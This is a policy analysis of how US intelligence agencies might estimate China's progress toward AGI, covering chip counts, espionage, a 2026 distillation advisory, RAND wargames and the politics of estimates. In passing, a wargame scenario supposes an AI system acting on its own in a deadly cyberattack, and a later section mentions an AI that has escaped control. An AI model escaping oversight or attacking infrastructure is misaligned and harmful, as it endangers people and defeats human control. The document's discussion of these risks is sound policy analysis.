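Compute has also been a poor guide to how far behind China is. OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025, nearly as many as the estimate for all of China at the end of that year. Tests in 2026 still found Chinese models only months behind, when an official who knew only those two figures might have expected years. Rented chips, distillation and more efficient methods could each partly explain why the gap was so small. Conversely, a Chinese laboratory with plenty of chips could fall behind if its research went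 badly.

Chip counts are more useful for judging what a rival can't do soon than what it is doing. If all of China's known and suspected compute could not complete a training run of a given size within a year, a claim that one laboratory is about to complete one deserves scepticism. If the compute would be enough, analysts need evidence from inside the laboratory, such as its records, messages or staff, to learn whether it is using its chips for such a run.

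## Intercepts, human sources and what AI companies know

To learn what a laboratory is doing with its chips, an agency needs either the laboratory's records and messages or a source who works there. The NSA is best placed to intercept the records and messages, and the CIA might recruit the source. Secret collection could reveal internal test results, unreleased models and the decisions of managers or party leaders, but not when AGI will arrive.

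### What each kind of collection is suited to

Interception works best on information an organisation has to write down or send. A laboratory training a large model produces schedules, error reports and tables of test scores, and hundreds of employees may discuss them. But encryption can make messages unreadable, and a careful laboratory can keep its most sensitive work on computers with no outside connection. Messages also lack context, so an analyst who reads an engineer's message that "the new run beat the old one" may not know what either run was.

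Human sources are usually better for learning intentions because they can answer follow-up questions and might know why managers moved chips between projects, or what a minister said at a meeting where nobody took notes. But they are few, slow to recruit and at severe risk. American officials told The New York Times in 2017 that China had killed or imprisoned up to twenty CIA informants between 2010 and 2012. An agency that loses its sources is unlikely to replace them within the few months that an American lead might last.

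| Question about the rival | What interception might supply | What a human source might supply | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| How good is its best unreleased model? | Internal test scores | An account of where the model fails | The tests may be unfamiliar, and staff may exaggerate |
| Has it handed its research over to AI systems? | Computer logs | A description of how the work has changed | Ordinary automation looks similar |
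| Have its leaders decided to race? | Orders and budgets | Private arguments and reasons | The leaders may be undecided |
| Is there a covert project? | Messages between a site and known researchers | The site's purpose | Very few people may know |

Published research on verifying AI agreements offers more on buildings and chips than on internal systems, although Wasil, Reed and colleagues include whistleblowers among the methods that need no consent from the host state. Insiders are especially important for detecting research. If Scher is right that a team can develop valuable techniques on eight chips, satellites and power monitoring will miss the work, and only the team's members or their files could reveal it. But no government can count on a whistleblower coming forward, especially in a state that imprisons informants.

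The NSA's power under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is also in dispute. It lets the agency obtain the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without a separate warrant for each person. DiMolfetta (2026), in *A powerful spying ability will sunset on Friday*, reported in June that the power was about to lapse because Congress had refused to renew it. Members were still arguing about renewal in November, according to Starks (2026), in *Don’t put Section 702 spying law renewal in defense bill*. For AI, the power matters most when Chinese engineers use American email, cloud services or models.

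### Who may analyse an intercept

The NSA has mainly collected signals and reported what they contain, leaving analysts elsewhere to combine them with other evidence. Section 501 of S. 4615, the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), would widen that role by letting the NSA's director "correlate and evaluate intelligence related to national security" and send the results to customers in Congress and the executive branch as the director thinks appropriate. The wording nearly matches the CIA's existing legal duty, but the NSA would be permitted, not required, to do this work.

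The section does not mention signals. The NSA could therefore combine an intercept about a training run with satellite images, chip sales data and an informant's report, and give officials its own judgement of Chinese AI. Section 507 separately puts the NSA's director in charge of coordinating the collection and analysis of signals across the agencies. The drafters mistakenly numbered both additions "Sec. 23" of the same statute, which will need to be corrected.

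A second opinion from staff with technical expertise could be valuable. Before the Iraq war, the Energy Department's specialists were right about the aluminium tubes when most agencies were wrong. But an agency that evaluates its own intercepts may trust them too much. An official might also count one intercept as two pieces of evidence if the CIA and the NSA each used it in an assessment.

Senator Tom Cotton reported the bill from committee on 20 May 2026, and it went onto the Senate's calendar. Vance (2026) reported in *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT* that the House Intelligence Committee approved its own version in July. The 8 December text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes an intelligence authorisation act as one of its nine divisions. The NSA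 will gain the new authority only if that division keeps section 501 and the defence bill becomes law.

### The September 2026 advisory on distillation

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The agencies wrote that such campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. They said the companies had extracted billions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024.

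SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the agencies accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and Zhipu of using GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to develop its models' reasoning. MiniMax reportedly switched its queries to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. The agencies also called DeepSeek's training-cost figure of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the cost of distilled data.

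They were more cautious about Beijing's role, writing that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld notes that they presented no direct evidence of state direction. To show the networks' scale, they cited industry disclosures of tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts running at once.

The models' release dates limit what the accusations can explain. The agencies said that DeepSeek's campaign contributed to the training of V3 and R1, but several of the American models they listed, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, came out months after R1's release in January 2025. DeepSeek could have used those models to improve later versions, but not R1, which caused the "Sputnik moment". Anthropic released Fable 5 only about five weeks before Kimi K3 came out, so Moonshot probably used it only late in training, if at all.

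The amount of copied text is a poor guide to its effect. Just Security, a law and policy site, reports that Anthropic claimed in February 2026 to have found about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and 16 million exchanges. If the exchanges averaged 1,000 tokens, they would total 16 billion tokens, about 0.1 per cent of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V3. But developers can use a small set of good answers to teach a model a particular skill. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 bilingual examples for training an Alibaba model.

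That case comes from a Reuters investigation, which AsiaOne published as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). The reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other documents, and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industry. Much of this evidence comes from the Chinese developers, so it does not depend on American companies or agencies. The reporters also found that, in its documents, the Chinese government encourages distillation but does not tell companies to distil American models.

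China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted on them, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry described distillation as common practice and said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. It did not deny that Chinese companies distil American models. Stan's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry also rejected the advisory. None of the six companies answered requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

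### How much of the narrowing gap does distillation explain?

Chinese companies are known to have used the outputs of American models, but it is unclear how much this has helped them. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the developers' work said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have a stake in the answer because the official's government wants to restrict distillation and the developers want credit for their work.

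Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* suggests one way to test the claims. A laboratory with less compute can improve algorithms and data faster than its rivals, replicate their innovations or train on their models' outputs (distillation). Only the first is likely to let it overtake them. If distillation is the main cause of China's progress, Chinese models should fall behind both when American companies cut off bulk users and when they reserve their best models for internal use, where outsiders cannot query them.

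Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, expected something similar in April. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), he argued that the abilities of distilled models might not hold up as American companies got better at detecting distillation. CNAS (2026) was more worried, arguing that Chinese developers keep the gains from each generation of American models they distil. Both could be right, because a model cut off from new American outputs keeps the skills it already has.

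Secret collection could reveal more than either government's public statements about how much outputs from American models have helped Chinese developers. Developers often train small models with and without a batch of data to see how much the data helps. If an agency obtained a Chinese laboratory's results from such experiments, it could estimate how much the American outputs had contributed. Those results would be a much better collection requirement than another count of suspicious accounts.

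### What the companies know, and what they want

American AI companies hold evidence that spies could not easily get. They can see which accounts send millions of similar queries and how quickly those accounts move to a new model. Their engineers have trained frontier models, so they can judge whether a claimed advance is plausible. Suppose the NSA intercepted a log in which a model's "loss", its error in predicting text, fell from 1.9 to 1.7. An experienced engineer would first ask whether both figures came from the same text, because otherwise they aren't comparable, while a newcomer might mistake the drop for a breakthrough.

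The agencies want more of this expertise. In NSPM-11, the White House told them to use special hiring and pay powers to recruit technical staff, and to set up the training curriculum and the reserve of outside experts. It also gave the NSA and others 120 days, until early October, to develop partnerships with willing companies to protect AI from threats including distillation. The partners may share threat intelligence and jointly test systems, and the government may help vet the companies' staff.

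The Senate's intelligence bill is less consistent. It lists a technology fellowship, but would close the DNI's foreign languages programme and move the National Intelligence University into a Pentagon university. Much of the evidence is in Chinese, so having fewer trained linguists would be a real loss unless other agencies made up the shortfall.

No one clearly has the job of deciding which questions about foreign AI come first. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created, called for an executive to lead collection on emerging technology. The CIA opened a mission centre for technology and transnational issues that October, but its remit is limited to the CIA. NSPM-11 makes foreign AI a priority for the DNI, though its public text does not mention a collection executive.

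Companies that supply evidence about their competitors have a conflict of interest. Anthropic and OpenAI gain if Washington restricts Chinese models, and they look better if Chinese engineers stole from them than if those engineers outdid them with fewer chips. A company's logs can still be good evidence that someone copied its answers, but its opinion about how much the copying helped deserves far less weight. An expert on loan from a company may have the same bias, especially if she owns its shares or plans to go back.

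Sources can also appear to confirm each other when they are repeating the same claims. Companies published accusations in February, the three agencies cited industry disclosures in September, and the House chairmen drew on the agencies' advisory in November, so these are not three independent findings. Agencies can reduce the problem by asking for the underlying records, comparing those of several companies and stating in the estimate who supplied them.

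The agencies recommended in the advisory that companies quietly alter their answers to suspected distillers, for example by changing the style or using a different correct line of reasoning. If the altered style later appeared in a Chinese model with public weights, anyone could test for it, and the result might be evidence of distillation. However, an honest customer who falls under suspicion might get worse answers without knowing why.

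### A source the rival may control

Secret evidence is harder to check than a benchmark score. Outsiders can download GLM-5.3 and repeat a test, but they can't question an informant whose existence is classified. Even inside the government, only a few analysts may know who the source is, and it's possible that none of them understands AI well. In the Iraq case, the Americans could not question Curveball themselves.

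The possibility of deception makes an informant's report weaker evidence. In an invented example, an informant says that his laboratory is within a year of AGI, which analysts had thought 10 per cent likely. An honest informant would say so in 60 per cent of cases where it was true and 10 per cent where it wasn't, so his report would raise their estimate to 40 per cent. If there is also a 30 per cent chance that Chinese security officers control him and want Washington to believe the claim whether or not it is true, the chance of hearing it becomes 72 per cent when the laboratory is close (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3) and 37 per cent when it isn't (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3). The report then raises the estimate only to 18 per cent.

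With the earlier threshold of 20 per cent, a government would speed up its AGI programme if it trusted the informant, but not if it allowed for deception. Hearing the same claim from him again would barely help, because a controlled informant would repeat it. Analysts could instead ask him to predict something they can check later, such as how the laboratory's next model will score on a private test. Several correct predictions would show that he has real access but not that he is loyal, since a security service can give away true but minor facts to make a later lie more believable.

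### When spying looks like preparation for sabotage

An intruder who can read a laboratory's training records may also be able to corrupt them. If Chinese engineers discover American software in their network, they may not know whether it was meant to measure progress, steal the model or ruin the next training run. Under MAIM, where covert tampering is the first step in stopping a rival's project, they would have good reason to assume it was meant for sabotage.

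The risk is greatest when the information is most valuable, because an American agency would search hardest if it thought a Chinese laboratory was close to AGI, which is also when Beijing would most fear an attack. Chinese leaders might respond by preparing to sabotage American laboratories, or by moving the project onto isolated computers, which would leave the United States knowing less. Barnett and Scher suggest taking a copy of an unreleased model to test it. This would give analysts excellent evidence of the model's capability, but it would be even harder to pass off as mere observation.

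The United States and the Soviet Union reduced a similar danger for satellites in their 1972 arms treaties by promising not to interfere with each other's national technical means of checking compliance. The United States and China have no comparable agreement about intrusions into AI laboratories, and neither is likely to admit to such intrusions in the AI dialogue their leaders have agreed to hold. An agency can limit the danger by collecting from office messages instead of the computers that run training, though it may learn less. Officials approving a riskier operation should know which decision the information would serve and whether a safer source could provide it.

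## What officials do with an uncertain estimate

No matter how well an agency collects intelligence, officials will usually have to act on an uncertain estimate of foreign AI. Public evidence on how they would do so comes mainly from exercises, a few American decisions since 2024, and older cases in which presidents acted on disputed intelligence.

### A Chinese moonshot, on paper

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises simulate a meeting of the president's most senior security advisers. Each lasts two hours and has 10 to 16 players, whom RAND picks for their professional backgrounds and knowledge. A facilitator plays the national security adviser, and the players represent departments such as State and Defense. They receive intelligence reports and news about a crisis, discuss what to do, and then learn how the crisis has developed.

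*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of a game about one such crisis. The players first read that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to launch a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company reported that it had crossed a threshold it considered AGI and asked for direct government support.

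Players often recommended investing in American AI and relaxing energy regulations. They also saw opportunities to give laboratories sensitive or even classified data. They disagreed about China. Players who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to counter China's progress or speed up America's, while those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with Beijing.

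The players wanted to know whether the technical claims were true, what was holding the companies back, and exactly how the United States would suffer if China reached AGI first. How much time they thought they had depended on how each defined AGI. Players who expected a lasting first-mover advantage favoured aggressive steps that would bypass the government's normal procedures, and they took the risk of destabilising relations with China less seriously.

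The scenario gave the players a report that the Party had made its decision. Real agencies would struggle to obtain such a report, and even with it the players disagreed. A better estimate of Chinese intentions would not have settled their argument, because much of it was about what AGI would do for its owner and how dangerous it would be.

Better evidence could have helped them judge the 12-month deadline. The first building at Horinger took 20 months, so a programme that had to build new data centres would probably miss the deadline, while one that took over existing ones might not. An adviser who knew this could have asked the agencies which China was planning.

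### Choosing a response before knowing the cause

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a different crisis. A cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and at first nobody knows who is responsible. When players suspected China, they wanted to prepare for a Chinese move elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were to blame, players wanted China in a coalition against them. If an AI system was acting on its own, players wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks. Mobilising against China would be hard to combine with the other two responses, which depended on its close help.

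Players looked for "no-regret" responses, which would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening cyber defences and isolating data centres that might be compromised. But they also said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them toward more aggressive action. An official unsure about a Chinese data centre could react in either way, by adding protection that is useful in any case or by striking early out of fear.

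### What the exercises can establish

Girven, also of RAND, counts 52 runs of the exercises across nine scenarios and describes their aim as preparedness rather than prediction. The exercises are good for finding questions that agencies could start studying before a crisis. When several groups independently ask whether AGI brings a lasting advantage, someone in government should be working on that question.

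These games are a poor guide to what a real president would do. The players had no preparation, faced no voters and knew that nobody would die. Only 17 of the 50 players in the four Robot Insurgency runs were current or former government principals or staff, and one group consisted of eleven analysts and one current or former staff member. RAND's analysts then decided from notes which issues had mattered most.

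Six runs are also too few to give a reliable percentage. If five of six randomly sampled groups had recommended speeding up, the share of all possible groups that would do so could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to nearly 100 per cent. RAND's groups were not randomly sampled, so the true uncertainty would be wider.

The runs also don't show how an estimate affects a group's advice, because every Two Moonshots group got the same Chinese programme. RAND could give every group the same report, labelled high confidence for half of them and low confidence for the rest, then compare their advice. Smith and colleagues plan a similar variation on their own scenario, in which players may be able to identify the attacker quickly.

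### A decision on disputed odds

In 2011 President Obama had to decide whether to send commandos to a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, where the CIA suspected Osama bin Laden was living. His advisers' estimates of the probability that bin Laden was there ranged from about 40 to 95 per cent. Obama later recalled treating the odds as even, and he approved the raid.

Obama could act without resolving the disagreement because he thought the raid was worthwhile at a 50 per cent chance that bin Laden was there, and a 95 per cent chance would only have strengthened the case. Officials may not be able to set aside a disagreement about China's progress in the same way. If their advisers' estimates run from 5 to 40 per cent and an expensive policy is worthwhile only above 20, the decision depends on which adviser they believe. The commandos also learned within minutes whether the CIA was right, whereas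 a government that starts an AGI sprint may wait years to learn whether its rival was sprinting too, and may never find out.

### The call for a new Manhattan Project

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission advises Congress, whose leaders appoint its twelve members. In November 2024, its first recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. It wanted multi-year contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon's highest priority rating for the supplies they needed.

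*U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter of the same report by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, describes Beijing's efforts to dominate future technologies and covers AI alongside quantum technology, biotechnology and batteries. The chapter is reasonable evidence that China wants to lead in AI, but it does not show that China had a state programme to build AGI. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, went further than the chapter and told Reuters that China was racing toward AGI.

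The journalist Garrison Lovely objected within days that the report did not back up Helberg's claim. Other critics attacked the policy itself. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argued in *The Manhattan Trap* that the beliefs used to justify a race also make it dangerous. If superintelligence would give its owner overwhelming power, rivals have reason to go to war to prevent its development, and its makers could easily lose control of it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who proposed MAIM, likewise warned in 2025 that China would respond if the United States ran such a project.

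In partial defence of the Commission, Chinese laboratories were closer than many Americans thought. The day after its report came out, DeepSeek released a preview of the reasoning model that became R1. But the Commission's proposal relied on a claim about intention, and a strong model from a private company is evidence of capability. The Commission also didn't say what finding about China would make the programme unnecessary, which would have been the sixth step in working backwards from the policy.

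Congress did not include the programme in the fiscal year 2026 defence act, though it did set up the Pentagon's steering committee on advanced AI. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which he compared to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, but it is an Energy Department effort to use AI in scientific research, not to build AGI. The idea of a race outlasted the proposal. The Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) recalls that the administration declared America "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence" in its July 2025 plan and presented the plan as the way to win.

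Officials have since drawn policy conclusions directly from the length of the American lead. *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said in June that the lead was six to nine months and argued that overregulation could lose it. Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra gave the same figure while arguing for action against distillation. Someone who favours pacing could also cite it as a reason to lengthen the lead before slowing down. Officials can't choose between these policies from the length of the lead alone. They would also need to know how long a given regulation would delay American developers and how much that delay would matter.

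### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026, Trump named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a new AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force". The task force coordinates federal work to keep America in the lead and protect Americans' interests, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members.

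The task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. AFP's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) reports that it is also meant to prevent regulation that stifles innovation. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the 120 days began when the members adopted a charter on 15 October, so they end on 12 February 2027. If METR's trend continues, the length of the software tasks that leading models can complete will slightly more than double in that time.

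At the first meeting, the members asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risk. It will cover cybersecurity and infrastructure, biological and other dual-use dangers, and control of models. Sacks is leading the study, according to Reuters' *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* (2026). The members also created committees on incident reporting and response, critical infrastructure, and law enforcement. A separate group led by Clayton and the National Cyber Director oversees a voluntary accord that AI companies signed in September.

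Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that participants at the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, but the leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notice of incidents. The most concrete result by early December was a timetable. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) relays a Semafor report that on 3 December officials and company leaders agreed on deadlines for four goals of the accord. The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by the end of December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists January dates for control standards and board reviews.

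None of the tasks announced so far is to estimate how close China is to AGI. On 31 January, twelve days before the task force's time runs out, the Pentagon's steering committee is due to give Congress a report that covers adversaries' progress. Clayton could ask his own agencies for an estimate before then, and the two reports would be more useful if they used the same definition of AGI.

### How close should analysts stand to policy?

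Sherman Kent argued in his 1949 book *Strategic Intelligence for American World Policy* that analysts should be close enough to policymakers to know their needs, but not so close that the analysts lost their objectivity. He thought too much distance was the more likely problem in his day, yet people remember him mainly for insisting on distance.

The political scientist Willmoore Kendall criticised the book that same year. He thought Kent's analysts were too preoccupied with prediction, as if foreign events would unfold the same way whatever the United States did. Kendall wanted them to help elected leaders identify what American policy could change.

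Kendall's objection applies unusually well to AI because Chinese laboratories rent chips from American companies and train on the answers of American models, so their progress depends partly on decisions made in Washington. An analyst who forecasts their progress without asking whether a chip rule or a distillation ban is coming will leave out some of the main causes. But if she learns which rule her director prefers, she can tell which forecast would help him.

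Closer contact with policymakers has made analysts better informed, but it has also led to accusations of slanted analysis. Robert Gates, who ran the CIA's analysis in the 1980s, pushed his staff to write papers that policymakers would find useful. When he was nominated for director in 1991, former subordinates told senators that he had slanted assessments of the Soviet Union. Gates denied it, and the Senate confirmed him.

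A more recent dispute concerned the National Intelligence Council's judgement in April 2025 that Venezuela's government was probably not directing the gang Tren de Aragua's activities in the United States. This undercut the administration's legal grounds for some deportations. While the council was preparing the document, the chief of staff to Tulsi Gabbard, Clayton's predecessor, asked for changes so that nobody could use it against Gabbard or the president. The council kept its main judgement. In May, Gabbard dismissed the council's two leaders, and her office accused them of politicising intelligence.

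### One official with both jobs

Clayton now oversees the estimates. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes him as also leading broad domestic discussions of technology and economic policy. The best argument for giving him both roles is that he knows which decisions are coming. The public text of NSPM-11 doesn't name any decisions for the agencies to work from, but as chairman of the task force he can pick one and send them a collection requirement the same day. He also meets the heads of laboratories whose engineers could tell his analysts whether a Chinese claim is plausible.

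John McCone, who ran the CIA from 1961 to 1965, is the best historical example in its favour. He oversaw Kent's office and also took part in President Kennedy's policy discussions. In August 1962 he suspected that the Soviet Union was sending air defences to Cuba to protect nuclear missiles. Kent's office thought missiles unlikely. McCone kept pressing his suspicion, which proved correct, on the president and his colleagues without forcing the office to adopt it.

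William Casey, director of the CIA under President Reagan, is an example against combining intelligence and policy roles. He sat in the Cabinet, argued for policies and ran the covert war in Nicaragua. Secretary of State George Shultz told Congress in 1987 that he had come to doubt some of the intelligence he received. Shultz wanted intelligence analysts kept apart from the people who carry out policy, because anyone who does both jobs is tempted to select information that favours the policy.

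Clayton would face that temptation if his agencies assessed China's progress. A short American lead supports the task force's aim of avoiding overregulation, as Sacks's argument shows. An estimate that China was years behind would weaken that argument, and an estimate that China had caught up would embarrass a task force charged with keeping America ahead. Since either finding would be unwelcome, outsiders could not correct for the bias by assuming it always runs in one direction. A manager who knows Clayton's public position might send an inconvenient draft back for more work without any order from him.

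The double role could also make an honest estimate less persuasive. If Clayton's agencies reported that China was about to reach AGI, sceptics in Congress would point out that Clayton had a policy to defend. Allies might raise the same objection when Washington needed their help.

The conflict is mostly potential so far, because the task force has concentrated on American companies. *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) found that Clayton had received mostly positive reviews in Washington. There are good reasons to involve someone with his access to secret information about threats. Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's former chief AI officer, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that the case for the task force is clear because the United States should lead in spotting new security threats and safety risks.

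But Clayton could get most of these benefits by attending the meetings while somebody else chaired them. He would still hear which decisions were pending and could still explain what the agencies knew. The case for making him chair depends on his skill at getting departments and companies to agree, which may be considerable but has little to do with intelligence work.

### How belief in a race can start one

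In 2025 RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, commissioned papers on the AGI race from experts in AI and security. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House, 2025) summarises the papers' discussion of whether the greater danger comes from the race itself or from the ambiguous period before AGI, when neither government knows how close the other is and each has to act on what it believes.

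The earlier loss figures show how a mistaken belief can become true. Suppose both governments face the same losses, which depend on whether the rival decides to race.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Own government holds back | 0 | 100 |
| Own government speeds up | 20 | 20 |

Suppose the United States and China should each speed up if they think the chance that the other will race is above 20 per cent. Both start at 10 per cent and hold back. A single signal is enough to push either government over the threshold if it is more than 2.25 times as likely to come from a rival that is racing as from one that is holding back. American analysts mistake a Chinese cloud-computing project for such a signal, and the United States speeds up. Chinese analysts then see real signs that the United States is racing. If they think those signs are six times as likely from a country that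 is racing as from one that is holding back, their estimate rises from 10 to 40 per cent, and China speeds up too.

Each government now loses 20 units when both could have lost nothing. The American analysts will also appear to have been right, because China is now racing. Anyone who scores their forecast against the outcome will reward a mistake that helped cause the race. To catch the mistake, a reviewer would have to ask when the Chinese sprint began and what Chinese leaders thought they were responding to.

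A public recommendation can act as a signal in the same way. Suppose a Chinese analyst saw a 10 per cent chance that the United States was about to race. She then read the Commission's call for a Manhattan Project and thought such a call was three times as likely if the United States was about to race as if it was not. Her estimate would rise to 25 per cent, which is enough for Beijing to speed up. If she knew that the Commission only advises Congress, she might think the call only 1.2 times as likely and raise her estimate to 12 per cent. Chinese misunderstandings of American institutions are therefore dangerous to Americans as well.

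This model assumes that neither side gains by racing alone. RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) introduces the choice with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two criminals each decide whether to betray the other. Each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but if both betray, both do worse than if both had stayed silent. The AGI model becomes a prisoner's dilemma if the only country to race gains, say, 30 units from its monopoly. That gain exceeds the 20-unit loss, so speeding up is better whether or not the rival races. Estimates of the rival's intentions would then not affect the choice.

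Katzke and Futerman argue that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, like the one in the table above, because winning would be so dangerous for the winner. If they are right, accurate intelligence about intentions and ways for each side to reassure the other could prevent a race. The Two Moonshots players were therefore right to ask about the first-mover advantage, since the answer determines how much other intelligence is worth.

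The spiral is not inevitable. Chinese companies compete with one another and may pursue AGI even if Washington shows restraint. An official who blames every sign of Chinese progress on American provocation could miss a real threat. Agencies can test whether China is reacting to the United States by looking at timing, such as whether Chinese budgets rise after American announcements or on their own schedule.

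### Protecting the analysts

A second team can challenge an estimate, but its conclusions depend heavily on who is in it. In 1976 the CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, gave a panel of outside experts known as Team B the same secret evidence on Soviet strategic aims that his own analysts had. Most of its members already took a grim view of Soviet intentions, and they concluded that the CIA had underestimated the threat. They projected that the Soviet Union would have about 500 of its new Backfire bombers by early 1984, roughly twice as many as it actually had by then. When they found no sign that the Soviet Union had deployed a system for detecting submarines by means other than sound, they suggested that it might have done so secretly.

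A team that treats missing evidence as proof of concealment can conclude that any country has a covert AI project. Agencies could instead appoint one team to argue that China is closer to AGI than the main estimate indicates and another to argue that it is further away. An amendment filed in the U.S. House in June would also create a Pentagon cell to report continuously on Chinese progress toward AGI. The cell would work under the department's chief AI officer and outside Clayton's office, which would give it some independence from him. But the chief AI officer also promotes AI within the American military and could benefit if China's progress seemed alarming.

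Officials can use dissent only if the estimate shows it to them. The Army and Navy were closer to the truth about the missile gap than the Air Force, and the public version of the 2002 Iraq estimate left out much of the doubt in the secret one. An estimate on AGI should name the agency that disagrees, give its reasons and state what evidence would settle the disagreement. Otherwise, readers could mistake a split between probabilities of 5 and 40 per cent for a consensus at 20.

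An unclassified summary lets outside specialists check the reasoning, and it can also change policy. In December 2007 US intelligence agencies published their high-confidence judgement that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in 2003. The finding made an American attack much harder to justify, and President George W. Bush later wrote that it had tied his hands. But a footnote defined the "program" as weapon design and covert uranium work, excluding the declared enrichment that many governments feared most. A summary that said "China has no AGI programme" could mislead readers in the same way unless its first sentence defined "AGI programme".

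A fixed publication schedule would make it harder for an official to release only the assessments that suit a policy. If Clayton promised a public summary every six months, people could notice a missing one, and analysts would know in advance that outsiders would read their work.

The estimate should also state what would make analysts revise it. For example, they might promise to reconsider within 30 days if two leading Chinese laboratories stopped releasing weights in the same quarter, or if a Chinese model matched the best American one on a private test. Officials could then tell whether a revision reflected new evidence or a shift in the political mood. An expiry date would also help, since AI can change greatly before anyone formally withdraws an old estimate.

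The law already provides some protections. In 2004 Congress told the DNI to make sure agencies do "red-team" analysis, to assign someone to check the quality of their work, and to appoint an official whom analysts can approach about politicisation. These protections all depend on the DNI, who is now the person most likely to have a conflict of interest. For estimates of foreign AI, Clayton could let the chairman of the National Intelligence Council send the final text to the president and the congressional intelligence committees at the same time as to him. Clayton could still attach his own disagreement, much as McCone kept his suspicion about Cuba separate from his office's estimate.

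### Asking the rival

Governments can also reduce their uncertainty by talking to each other. Players in all four Robot Insurgency runs wanted to set up a back channel to China before a crisis, for dealing with an AI system that had escaped control. Axios reported that in September 2026, after a summit with China, the United States announced an AI dialogue between the two governments and a channel for reporting AI incidents.

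The channel could prevent one kind of false alarm. If a Chinese AI agent broke into American networks by accident, Beijing could warn Washington before American officials took it for an attack. Chinese officials could likewise ask about an American incident instead of guessing. The dialogue is better suited to misunderstandings that develop more slowly, such as what "Super Intelligence" means in an American order or what an advisory commission has the power to do.

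Neither would show how close China is to AGI. Chinese officials have no obligation to reveal their best models, and a government hiding a covert project would use the same channel to deny it. American analysts should therefore treat what they hear like a statement from any interested source and check it against other evidence. Even a false statement may be useful later, because it gives analysts a specific claim to test.

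A channel also has to work when relations are tense. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. The two governments could practise by exchanging reports on minor AI incidents every few months, even when little has happened. Each side would then learn how quickly the other normally replies, and an unusual silence would be worth investigating.
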